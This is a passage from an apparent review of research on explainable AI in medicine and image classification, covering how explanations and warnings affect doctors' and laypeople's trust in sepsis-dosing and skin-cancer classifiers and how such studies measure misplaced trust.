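| System's suggestion with important features | 85 | 0.05 |

The suggestion changed what doctors prescribed, but the list of features did not change it further. Doctors took about as long to decide with the list as without it. They rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the advice more closely.

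The list was a weak explanation of the dose. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The researchers ranked a feature as important if the patient's value was close to the group's average. If the group's average heart rate is 110 and the patient's is 111, heart rate could top the list even if it had nothing to do with the suggested dose. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. A SHAP chart of how each feature changed the dose might have influenced doctors more, or they might have ignored it too.

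More influence would not necessarily have been better, because an explanation that made doctors follow a harmful suggestion would also have counted as influential. Nagendran and colleagues measured how far doctors moved towards the advice, not whether the advice was right, because there is no agreed correct dose for most sepsis patients.

Other researchers get around this problem by constructing advice that is clearly bad. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* defines unsafe advice as advice that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists checked the advice used in its simulation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes six simulated patients, for whom doctors in a pilot test agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels. Such cases can show whether doctors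 reject bad advice, but not whether they recognise good advice that departs from normal practice, even though these systems are meant to improve on it.

Doctors may be fairly good at filtering advice without a display of features. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first compared a system's recommendations with the original treatment of 6,928 patients and found the recommendations better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical-care doctors in the United States advice on six complex decisions. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3 percent of decisions, while following the advice every time would have been right in only 31.8 percent. Doctors who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9 percent. Because Sivaraman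 and colleagues scored the quality of decisions, they could detect misplaced trust, which they would have missed by measuring only the advice's influence.

### Warnings, experience and image classifiers

Research on image classifiers gives more reason to worry about misplaced trust. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found that the maps improved performance, but more found no effect, and declines were not uncommon. The maps also led people to assume that the classifier was right, and so to agree with wrong or uncertain predictions. Results varied widely between and within studies, so they don't establish what effect a particular display will have. But a study of an agent should include cases in which the agent is wrong, because a display that only makes people more likely to agree with the agent will look helpful whenever the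 agent is right.

One possible remedy is to warn users about a model's limits before they start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 members of the British public and a classifier that detects skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, participants saw a cancer score, a reliability score and a saliency map, then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples; three saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both; and the last was also told that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the prediction and the map.

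The warning did not make people more cautious. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who received it rated their trust at about 73, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. They may have taken the warning as a sign of honesty or found the accompanying examples reassuring. Ventura and colleagues also calculated how far each person's trust was from six measures of the classifier's actual performance. The group with the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on only three of the six.

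The set of cases that people saw accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in these distances, compared with 3 percent for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but much of the 31 percent may be an artefact. If everyone rated their trust at 70 regardless of what they saw, people whose cases had an accuracy of 70 percent would look perfectly calibrated. People whose cases had an accuracy of 50 percent would be 20 points off, even though nobody had noticed any difference in quality. The set of cases accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

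Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, though they could not fit a reliable statistical model to test this directly. Participants were never told which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. A study of a temporal saliency display could easily provide that feedback by showing the agent's action after each prediction, as Anderson and colleagues did in their strategy game. It could also ask participants how sure they are of each prediction.
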